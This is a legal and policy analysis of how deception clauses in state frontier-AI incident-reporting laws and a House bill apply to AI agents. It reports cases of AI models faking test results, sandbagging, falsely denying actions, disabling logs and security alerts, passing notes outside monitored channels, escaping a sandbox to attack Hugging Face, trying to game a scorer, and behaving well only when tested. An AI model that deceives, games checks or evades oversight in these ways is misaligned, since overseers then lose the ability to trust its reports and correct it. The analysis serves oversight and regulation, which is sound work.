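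A faked test result is the clearest of the seven. Arnold and Llerena recount a case from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, in which a model that was supposed to update a web app instead took a screenshot of a fake version. A fake is of little use unless somebody believes it, so its purpose is hard to dispute. The result is also an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material. The functional definition is the slowest to apply, because a single fake doesn't show that the behaviour is systematic. To show that, the company might have to repeat the task many times or study what its training had rewarded. A law that used only this definition would tend to miss the first occurrence.

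Definitions of deception differ most on whether silence counts. An agent asked to speed up a program might do so by removing a safety check, then report only that the program now runs twice as fast. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if it leaves out information needed to keep a claim, practice or reasonable expectation from misleading. The agent's omission meets that test because "twice as fast" is misleading without mention of the removed check. It would not meet the test if the agent had made no claim and nobody expected a report.

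Intent is harder to infer from silence than from a statement. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses an experiment in which a model was asked to write positive comments about a company's electric vehicles. When asked during an audit to report any unethical requests, the model did not mention this one. The researchers who ran the experiment called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have regarded the request as unethical.

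Researchers call deliberately poor performance sandbagging. It is hard to establish whether the poor performance was deliberate and whose purposes it served. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model was told to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and did so. They object that this may show only that models follow instructions. In another experiment, a model did worse on a test after learning that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. That result fits the functional definition better, because the score fell when a low score brought a benefit. The effect-based definition would also count a low score caused by a badly worded test, since evaluators would still underrate the model.

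A false denial shows intent only if the agent had the relevant facts when it replied. Suppose an engineer asks an agent whether it switched off the log, and it falsely answers no. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the problem with a guessing game. A model must secretly choose a number, reply only that it has done so, and name the number later. If the experimenter repeats the game with identical text up to the last question, and allows random variation only in the final answer, the model may name different numbers, which shows that it had not settled on one earlier. Likewise, an agent that no longer has access to the command that stopped the log may be making up an answer rather than hiding the truth.

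Shkolnikov also proposes a test of whether a falsehood serves a purpose. The experimenter compares how strongly a model favours denying an insider trade it made with how strongly it favours admitting to one it did not make. Both answers are false, but only the denial protects the model's gains. A model that favours both falsehoods is probably just inaccurate.

In the last case, two agents leave each other notes in a file that no monitor reads. Every note may be true. The overseers don't know about the notes, but they don't necessarily believe anything false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a disagreement about whether keeping people ignorant in this way is deception. The argument for calling it deception is much stronger if the agents also keep up a bland exchange in the monitored channel, because overseers would then have reason to think they were seeing the whole conversation.

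None of the definitions covers a model that breaks a rule openly. An agent that connects to a forbidden network and records the connection in its log has deceived nobody, however dangerous the connection is. This distinction could decide whether a real incident counts as deception. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might simply have used every available means to solve their task. Public accounts did not establish whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

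### Whether a model can intend to deceive

The intent-based definition assumes that a model can have intentions, and there are serious reasons to doubt this. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Enthusiasm for this research fell sharply after the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest famous "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

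Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. Many rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions or never specify what would count as evidence, and they describe their findings in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires. One widely cited anecdote, that GPT-4 misled a hired worker, comes from the model's system card, a document describing the model and its testing. A researcher had suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

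Role-play poses a deeper problem. Models can take on many characters, and experimenters often supply the role and the motive. The resulting behavior may reveal little about how a model acts in other settings, just as playing a gangster convincingly reveals little about how an actor behaves at home. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model's beliefs change easily with context, which can make it harder to attribute beliefs to models than to people or animals.

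A machine can appear deceitful by chance. Shkolnikov imagines one that tosses a coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, although the two tosses are unrelated.

Some evidence supports the other side, at least about beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to differently framed questions. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked those answers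 correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models.

This supports saying that a capable model "believed" the log was off, as shorthand for how it would act, but it doesn't show that the model wanted anyone to think otherwise. Shkolnikov comes closer to testing that. In some of his experiments on two families of open-weight models, what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a misleading answer. He still declines to conclude that the deception was the model's own, because the strategy may have come from its training data or instructions.

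*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes two ways around the dispute. One is to weaken the definition of deception so that it covers systems without beliefs or intentions. The other is to look inside models for states that work like beliefs and intentions. A legislature can adopt a weaker definition immediately, but looking for such states depends on unfinished research.

Deceptive behaviour is probably enough to trigger a reporting duty. The duty requires the company to describe what it has observed, such as a command that stopped a log and a false statement that the log was running, without blaming the model. Even if the agent was only playing the part of a deceitful assistant, it still switched off a real log. Shkolnikov himself accepts that deceptive behaviour can cause harm without an intentionally deceptive mechanism. Arnold and Llerena add that it will often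 be impossible to tell whether an event was deception without further information, which incident reports are supposed to provide.

However, conduct alone does not distinguish a lie from a mistake, and if developers had to report every false statement, officials would mostly receive reports of mistakes. The law needs to require some outward sign of purpose or benefit. One such sign would be that the statement conceals the model's own breach of a rule, as the agent's sentence about its log did. Moran's House bill takes a similar approach. It covers "behavior expressing that the model is attempting" to deceive, so a developer would have to assess the signs of an attempt but not prove a mental state.

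### Who has to be deceived

The state laws require deception "against the frontier developer". A company has no beliefs apart from those of its people, so an employee who reads and believes a false summary is the obvious victim. Automated monitors matter too, because software does most of the initial checking, but they are a harder case because, on the traditional definition, only something capable of belief can be deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts, however, that a person can lie to other people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. A model that feeds false information to a monitor could deceive the engineers who rely on it in the same way. Chen and colleagues go further and allow the deceived party to be an evaluation system or another AI.

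If a court rejected both views, a model that fooled the software so well that no person ever looked would not count as having deceived anyone. The effect-based definition also has a gap here, because an output that gets past a classifier but would not fool any engineer is unlikely to mislead a reasonable overseer.

The state wording also leaves out people outside the company. Suppose an agent working for a customer switches off the customer's log and misreports this to the customer's engineer. This suggests the same thing about the model as deceiving the developer would, but the model did not deceive the developer. Deceiving an independent evaluator might count if the developer relied on the evaluator's results and so came to share the false belief. That argument would fail if the evaluator worked for a government and did not share its findings with the developer.

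Moran's bill uses "evaluators or operators" instead, which covers outside testers regardless of who employs them. It defines neither term, so "operators" could mean only the developer's own staff, or it could include a business that runs the model for its own purposes. Even the broader reading leaves out an executive who approves a release after reading a misleading safety analysis written by a model, because the executive neither tests nor runs the model. Other parts of the same category, such as attempts to evade human oversight, might cover that case. The deception wording does not cover members of the public.

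Adding customers would also have a limited effect while the developer has the duty to report. The developer may not see what happens on a customer's systems, and it cannot report what it has no reason to suspect. Unless the developer's own monitoring detected a lie to a customer, the lie would become reportable only after the customer noticed it and told the developer.

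## Subverting controls, and the exception for evaluations

A lie to the developer triggers the deception clause only if the model uses it "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. An agent that falsely blames a slow network for its late work has lied, but every safeguard still works. None of the three state laws defines "subvert", which ordinarily means to undermine something, often from within. That meaning leaves open whether the undermining has to succeed, whether the model has to aim at it, and which safeguards count.

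### Attempts and purposes

Suppose an agent tells its monitor it is making a routine backup when it is copying files it has no permission to open. The monitor detects the mismatch and blocks the copy. The agent has used a deceptive technique but has not defeated any safeguard.

The wording favours counting a failed attempt, because "to subvert" describes the purpose of the deception. In AGORA's copy of the Californian text, the same list covers a theft of weights only if it "results in" death or injury, and a loss of control only if it is "causing" them, but the legislature attached no such word to subversion. A company could reply that a deception the monitor caught at once shows little danger, but that argument concerns the risk condition, which is a separate element.

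Requiring success would also leave very little to report. A developer usually learns of a deception because its monitoring worked, so the only reportable cases would be those that succeeded for a while before being discovered. METR's online list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 incidents in which an agent used some deception and knowingly went beyond its task. In five of the listed incidents, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found none in which an agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so none of the 25 would qualify if subversion meant achieving one of those things.

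An agent's purpose is harder to establish. For example, an engineer might require an agent to run a set of safety checks before approving its code. If the agent runs out of time, falsely reports that every check passed, and gets approval, it has defeated a control, but it may only have been trying to finish the task.

"To" normally introduces a purpose, and reading it that way excludes honest mistakes. That purpose can be a means to a further goal. A burglar who cuts an alarm wire wants the jewellery, but he still disables the alarm on purpose. Similarly, if the agent reported passes because the engineer would otherwise have withheld approval, it lied to get past the control, even if it also had a further goal. If it would have claimed success even with no approval at stake, the failure of the control was a side effect.

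A lie told after the act can also subvert monitoring, because monitoring includes review by people. The agent that switched off its log later described this falsely in its summary, which gave the engineer a reason not to look. A company would therefore have a weak argument that the lie itself subverted nothing because the log was already off. The argument would be stronger if the engineer already had the complete record open and the agent lied only about its motive.

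### Instructions taken as permission

An engineer asks an agent to keep notifications to a minimum while it reorganises some code, and the agent turns off the security team's alerts. If it says so in its summary, it has weakened a control without deceiving anyone, and the clause does not apply. If it later denies touching the alerts, misunderstanding the request may explain why it turned them off, but does not explain the denial.

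Two real cases from October 2026 resemble this one. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, one agent suppressed automatic security alerts after deciding that an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the alerts. Another removed a safety monitor while copying existing code and later wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

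This makes an innocent slip less likely, since the agents had noticed the issue, but it does not establish that they meant to evade monitoring. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the behaviour could be an example of "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company is testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify doing so. If they do, the supposed permission is a pretext. Even if the agents ultimately wanted only to finish their task, as the benign explanation suggests, they could still have weakened the safeguard deliberately.

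The clause covers the developer's controls, so the developer must be the one to give permission. One engineer's request for fewer messages is hardly the company's consent to silence its security alerts. If the agent sincerely misread the request, it might still have had no purpose to subvert anything, but a company would struggle to rely on that if the agent then hid what it had done.

### Unwritten controls

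Suppose a team tells each agent at the start of a task to stay out of the payroll folder, but no company policy mentions the rule. An agent opens the folder and reports that it stayed out. The company might argue that an informal instruction is not one of its "controls".

The Californian text gives that argument little support. The word "documented" appears in the definition of a frontier AI framework, the safety plan that large developers must publish, but nothing in the text applies it to the controls in the deception clause. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but need not write a framework. If only the controls in a framework counted, the deception clause could not apply to a small developer without one.

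Published frameworks are also too general to identify specific controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the Californian law, states that "access is tightly managed" and "environments are continuously monitored". Almost any deception about access would breach the first statement, and neither statement identifies a particular folder or log. A control still has to exist in some form, such as a technical setting or an instruction. If nobody had told the agent to avoid the payroll folder and nothing had blocked it, the team's expectation that it would stay out would not have counted as a control.

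In practice, the developer will be the first to answer all these questions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company investigates possible incidents and decides whether they meet the legal criteria for reporting.

### Why the clause exempts some tests

Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on 14 models from six companies to look for serious misalignment. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested models for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after the researchers trained it to reason about a set of rules against scheming.

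At the first of those rates, 10,000 test runs would produce about 1,300 covert actions. Without an exception, a developer would have to decide whether each one was reportable, and the companies that tested most thoroughly would have the most cases to review. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar incentive. If only a risk assessment can trigger a reporting duty, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously.

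Some test results become public despite the exception. When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. For a model that stays inside the company, the state receives only the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

### A narrow and a broad reading

The exception can be read narrowly, to cover only tests built to elicit deception against the developer's controls, or broadly, to cover anything a model does during testing. The difference became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

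KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exception broadly that month, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, read it more narrowly. The test was meant to measure how well the models could attack computer systems in a controlled setting. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so they thought this element of the clause was arguably met.

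The text supports the narrow reading. The exception is for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" refers to the deception described earlier in the sentence. If every test were exempt, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be redundant. The legislature could also have excluded testing in general, as it did when it defined "deploy" to leave out giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. But the reporting duty does not depend on deployment. Catastrophic risk can come from a model's "development" too, and each report must say whether the incident involved internal use.

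Other restatements of the clause keep the evaluation exception. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, refers to an evaluation "designed to trigger that behavior". A 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic repeats the Californian wording almost exactly. KQED's account also left out the deception clause itself, describing the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. Those categories have no evaluation exception, so if a model escaped control during a test and caused a death, the developer would have to report it.

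California's legislative findings give the broad reading some support, because they connect incident reporting with the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. But they also refer to warning the government when dangerous capabilities emerge, which can happen long before release. The word "context" could also cover everything surrounding a test, but even then a hacking test would not be one designed to elicit deception.

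State officials have not settled the point. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an Office of Emergency Services official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The reason could be the exception, but it could equally be the absence of injury or the risk condition.

Even the narrow reading leaves some cases unclear. Suppose researchers build a test in which an agent can lie to a fictional supervisor. The agent does so, but it also falsifies the real experiment's records, which misleads the researchers. The company could argue that the exception applies because it designed the test to elicit deception. The exception should probably be read to cover only the lie the researchers set out to provoke, since the false records deceive real staff about a real safeguard.

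### Most known incidents come from testing

The choice between the readings matters more because few reported incidents come from deployed systems. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports dated between January 2025 and late September 2026. Twelve of the incidents came from evaluations, six from internal tests, three from agents that reached public services from training or evaluation environments, and only one from a deployed system.

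Bouke included an event if a language-model agent, acting through tools, caused or tried to cause an effect outside the scope its operator had approved. The event also needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer, an evaluator or a government body; press coverage alone was not enough. Twenty of the 22 events had an effect outside the approved scope. The other two were designed experiments whose effects stayed inside a sandbox.

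A broad exception would remove at least the 12 evaluations. It would remove 18 incidents if internal tests counted as testing, and 21 if the three training or evaluation environments also counted, leaving only a case in which an agent deleted a company's production database. The narrow exception would remove far fewer. Even the two designed experiments might not qualify, because one concerned resistance to shutdown and the other involved an agent that took its concerns to regulators and the media without permission.

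These figures do not show how many reports California would receive. Bouke's audit included a question about concealment, but its published table of incidents has no column for it, and some of the tests belonged to outside bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that have no duty under the state laws. The audit covers only incidents its search found in public, and developers can watch their tests more closely than a customer's use. The totals also depend partly on how one counts incidents, since one entry groups several METR cases and another covers an episode with about 1,200 agents. A second extraction checked three of the audit's other questions about each incident, but not the setting in which it arose.

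Still, a gap of 21 to one is large enough to remain despite considerable error. A broad exception would exclude most of the settings in which people have so far seen agents exceed their limits. A company could also avoid reporting deception during an agent's overnight work on real files by calling that work a trial.

### Training runs

A training run is neither deployment nor clearly an evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer's system adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Each attempt looks like a small test, but its main purpose is to change the model rather than measure it. The distinction is unclear even in Bouke's audit, which describes one OpenAI document as a "training-run report" but classes the incident in it as an internal test.

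Under the narrow reading, it rarely matters whether training counts as evaluation. The exception would not cover an agent that hides a shortcut from its monitor while learning to program, because that training was not designed to elicit deception. The exception might apply if a developer provoked deception during training to train it away. That would fit the reason for the exception, though it would stretch the usual meaning of "evaluation".

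Another part of the Californian law may leave a gap early in a model's first training run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and on a strict reading such a model does not yet qualify. The company counts as a frontier developer once it begins training on that scale, but it may not yet have a frontier model to report on. The gap should close once the run passes 10^26 operations.

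Incidents in training can stay hidden for months. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German software wiki as a message board, which Bouke says happened during training. In September, a day after outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

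A reporting duty has little effect if nobody watches for incidents. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as break-ins and access to confidential information (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The head of an AI controls company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could shut out smaller rivals, but that the protections might be necessary.

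### Models that suspect a test

Models have become better at recognising evaluations, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that this might distort its results on covert behaviour. The exception depends on how people designed the test, so whether the model believes it is being tested should not matter. If an agent doing real work lies to its monitor because it wrongly thinks it is being tested, the developer cannot claim the exception.

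The law should not depend on whether a model believes its target is real, because a model that mistakes a real company for part of a test can harm the company before it realises the mistake. According to Bouke, Google's Gemini intruded into real systems three times during an outside evaluation and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.

The opposite case is more troubling. Suppose a model recognises a test for deception and behaves honestly only so that its developer will release it. It has told no lie inside the scenario, but it has misled the real evaluators about how it would otherwise act. On the narrow reading, the company might have to treat this as deception that the test was not designed to elicit. In practice, this deception is hard to detect because an outside observer sees only that the model passed.

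### The narrower exception in Moran's bill

Moran's bill in the House of Representatives exempts elicited behaviour only if the evaluation was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate similar behaviour in deployment. The table compares this with the two readings of the state laws. "Counts" means only that the exception does not apply; the other elements of each trigger must still be present.

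| Where the deception happens | State laws, narrow reading | State laws, broad reading | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test built to elicit it | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt only if all three conditions hold |
| A test of some other ability, such as hacking | Counts | Exempt | Counts |
| An ordinary training run | Counts, once the model passes the computing threshold | Exempt if training is treated as testing | Counts |
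| Internal use for real work | Counts | Counts, unless the company can call it a test | Counts |

The third condition makes the greatest difference. Suppose a developer builds a test in which an agent can hide a failed task from its supervisor, and the agent does so in one run out of 20. Researchers usually run such tests to find out whether an agent would do the same in ordinary use, so the exemption is harder to claim for a more realistic test.

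The condition would send the government the most informative results, but it would also give a reluctant company a reason to keep its tests artificial or to avoid saying what the results imply. The company could also argue that the model had recognised the test, so its behaviour there indicated nothing. But a model that expects scrutiny has a reason to behave better than usual, so one that deceives its overseers anyway may do so more often when it thinks nobody is checking.

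## The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk

A developer has to report a model's deception of it only if the deception happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", even when the model subverts a real safeguard outside any exempt test. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element of the deception clause to satisfy. It is also hard to interpret, because the state laws define catastrophic risk at length but not "demonstrates", "materially" or "increased".

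### What counts as a catastrophic risk

AGORA's copy of the Californian Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

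All the harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each might not qualify. Property can be intangible, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a fall in the value of shares does not count. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
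- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York.

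A developer applying the deception clause therefore has to decide whether the risk, the contribution to the disaster, and the increase in the risk are all material.

### The overlap with the deception itself

A model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls comes very close to "evading the control of its frontier developer", which is one of the kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk condition is therefore defined partly by the conduct it is supposed to qualify.

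Courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and this condition has one if it is about scale. Under the definition, evasion matters only if it could contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the developer has to consider what the model could do while nobody was watching. An agent with strong hacking skills and access to the company's servers could do far more harm than one that can only rename files in one folder, even if both told the same lie. A regulator could argue instead that every successful subversion meets the condition, because the model has already shown one of the behaviours that the Act associates with catastrophe, but that reading would make the condition redundant.

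The overlap does make the condition easier to meet in one respect. Because evasion is on the list in its own right, a developer does not need to link the lie to a weapon or a crime. In the example from Wiener's office, the model lied about a safeguard against biological weapons, which linked the lie directly to mass killing. But a lie about an ordinary activity log could also be enough if the model was capable of serious harm.

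### Raising a risk or revealing one

An event might "demonstrate" increased risk by making a catastrophe more likely, or by revealing a danger that already existed. In the invented case, the company was slightly less safe while the agent's log was off, because it would have missed anything else the agent did. That added danger ended when the engineer restored the log. If only danger created by the event counted, developers would rarely have to report a deception they had caught in time.

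If revealing a danger is enough to meet the requirement, it matters less that the agent was only tidying test files. An agent that hides its actions during a trivial job might also hide them when more is at stake, and it may have had that tendency long before anybody noticed.

The wording favours this second reading. The condition contains none of the causal words that the legislature used for stolen weights and loss of control, and McDermott paraphrases it as covering deception that "shows" a materially increased risk. This reading also prevents a company from retraining the model within the 15-day deadline and then arguing that it has nothing to report, because retraining may reduce the danger but does not change what the deception revealed.

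The clause is less clear about how strong the evidence has to be. "Demonstrates" suggests a firmer standard than "indicates", and a company might argue that an event meets it only by showing that the model probably has a lasting tendency to evade oversight. One event will seldom show that. But risk is a matter of probability, so evidence can raise it considerably even if the model is still unlikely to have that tendency. Because the clause is about risk, it should probably cover such cases.

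### Increased compared with what?

The clause does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. If developers compared each model with its predecessor, they would almost always find an increase, because most improvements in capability also raise the potential consequences of a model's actions, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Yet a deceptive model that replaced an equally capable and equally deceptive one would show no increase, however dangerous both were.

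The developer's last risk assessment is a more practical baseline. A regulator could compare an incident with the safety framework and regular risk summaries that large developers already produce. But a company that had already rated its model as dangerous would have less of an increase to report than one that had been complacent. Smaller frontier developers may have no assessment to compare with.

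A third possible baseline is the risk society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis quotes advice from Bommasani and colleagues to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond that level. Search engines do not deceive their operators, so almost any deception would count as an increase. However, the committee used the idea to explain which catastrophes the bill should cover, and did not apply it to the deception clause.

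The increase in risk is probably best measured against the risk the developer had good reason to believe the same model posed just before the event. This baseline isolates what the deception adds, works for developers of any size, and prevents them from relying on careless assessments. People may still disagree about what a developer had good reason to believe.

### A worked example of "materially"

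These figures are invented for illustration. Before the night of the missing log, the company puts the chance that its model persistently evades oversight at 2%. It judges that a model with this tendency is eight times as likely to do what the agent did as a model without it. It puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 if the model has the tendency and 1 in 100,000 if it doesn't.

Among 1,000 models that look just like this one, a 2% rate would mean that 20 are evasive and 980 are not. If 40% of the evasive models and 5% of the others would behave as the agent did, a ratio of eight to one, then 8 evasive models and 49 others would do so. The company's model is among those 57, so the chance that it is evasive is 8 in 57, or about 14%.

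The overall risk is the average of the two yearly chances, weighted by how likely each kind of model is. Before the event, it was 2% of 1 in 1,000 plus 98% of 1 in 100,000, or about 3 in 100,000. Afterwards, the weights are 14% and 86%, so the risk is about 15 in 100,000.

The risk has risen fivefold, which most people would call material. But the increase is about 0.01 percentage points, which a company could easily call negligible. Two developers could therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about whether they had to report.

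The table shows how the result changes if the evidence is weaker, or if the company was more suspicious to begin with.

| Assumptions | Chance the model is evasive | Yearly chance of catastrophe, per 100,000 | Relative rise | Absolute rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% to 14% | 3 to 15 | 5 times | 0.012 |
| Behaviour only twice as likely from an evasive model | 2% to 4% | 3 to 5 | 1.6 times | 0.002 |
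| Company already put the chance at 20% | 20% to 67% | 21 to 67 | 3.2 times | 0.046 |

The suspicious company's relative rise is smaller than that of the company in the original example, but its absolute rise is larger, so the choice of measure also affects which company has the stronger reason to report.

An absolute test may be impossible to meet when catastrophes are rare. On these figures, even a company that was certain its model persistently evaded oversight would face a yearly risk of only 0.1%, so no deception could meet the condition if "materially" meant a rise of one percentage point. A purely relative test could count increases in negligible risks, because a rise from one in a billion to five in a billion is also fivefold. The definition of catastrophic risk partly corrects this by requiring the risk itself to be foreseeable and material. A relative test combined with that minimum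 would fit the Act better than an absolute test alone.

Another option is to adapt the consumer-law test of materiality and ask whether the increase in risk should change what a careful developer or official does next. An extra 12-in-100,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of about $120,000 a year. That would easily justify spending a few days searching other logs for the same behaviour, and would probably justify filing the short statement that California requires.

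### The case for the condition

Without the condition, the company would have to report the agent's false sentence about its log no matter how weak the model was or how little it could access, as the July 2025 draft would have required. A developer that runs thousands of agents might find many such sentences. The Office of Emergency Services has to review every report a developer submits, so trivial reports would take up officials' time. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

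The condition also ties the duty to the law's purpose. In its findings, the legislature cited the need to alert policymakers and the public to "serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems. Dishonesty by a model is worrying mainly because of what it might lead to, so a legislature concerned with catastrophe has good reason to require some connection between the deception and catastrophic risk.

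Officials may, however, apply the condition more strictly than its wording requires. In August 2026, two Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, listed injury or death to 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, among the requirements for a report. She said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about a major cyberattack that cost less than that. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention the deception clause.

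That clause does not require such damage to occur, or even to be likely, only that the risk of it has materially increased. If companies also treat the figures as a threshold for actual harm, the condition will exclude serious warnings along with trivial ones. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the Hugging Face breach fell short of the law's thresholds, then said the office was still evaluating them. The office's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists what developers can submit but gives no guidance on when a risk has materially increased.

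### The circularity objection

Arnold and Llerena object that, under this condition, a developer has to know that an event indicates greater danger before it has any duty to report, even though reporting is meant to help people find that out.

In the worked example, the developer would need to know why the agent switched off its log, because the eight-to-one ratio depends heavily on the reason. If the agent's instructions would have pushed almost any model to do the same, the ratio falls towards one and the developer learns very little from the event. Arnold and Llerena list similar unknowns about the Hugging Face breach, drawing on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. These unknowns include how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the prompts and incentives put the models under strong pressure, and how far the models' safeguards differed from those on released models. Answering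 such questions may take a long investigation, possibly by outsiders.

Some of the relevant evidence may be outside the company. If five developers each see one agent lie about its log, each may reasonably treat the episode as a curiosity, and only someone who receives all five reports can see a pattern.

Defenders of the condition can reply that a developer needs only an estimate of the risk. It has the logs, the model and the staff who understand them, and large developers already have to assess catastrophic risk. In California, a developer can amend its report if it learns more, and in New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period.

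This reply works for a company that suspects a serious problem and is willing to say so, but much less well for one that wrongly concludes the risk has not changed, because that company files no report and so has none to amend. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that keeps quiet about an incident may not have made any statement. Failing to file a needed report is also a much more serious mistake than filing an unnecessary one, because it could deprive the state of its only warning, while an unnecessary report takes up some of an official's time.

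## The clause applied to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Of the three states' reporting duties, only California's was certainly in force at the time.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from high-risk hacking, to measure the most they could do. It had confined the agents to a sandbox without direct internet access.

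OpenAI later let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target. The test's creators estimated that this was impossible for roughly 30% to 40% of targets. OpenAI had set these impossible tasks unintentionally.

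OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were communicating on an unauthorised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose servers they broke into on 11 July. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI kept inside the company. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

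OpenAI's July statement said the models had broken in to get solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues thought instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. By their account, the agents had already worked out how to produce the codes without attacking their targets, but believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its code by a forbidden route. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the codes they already had.

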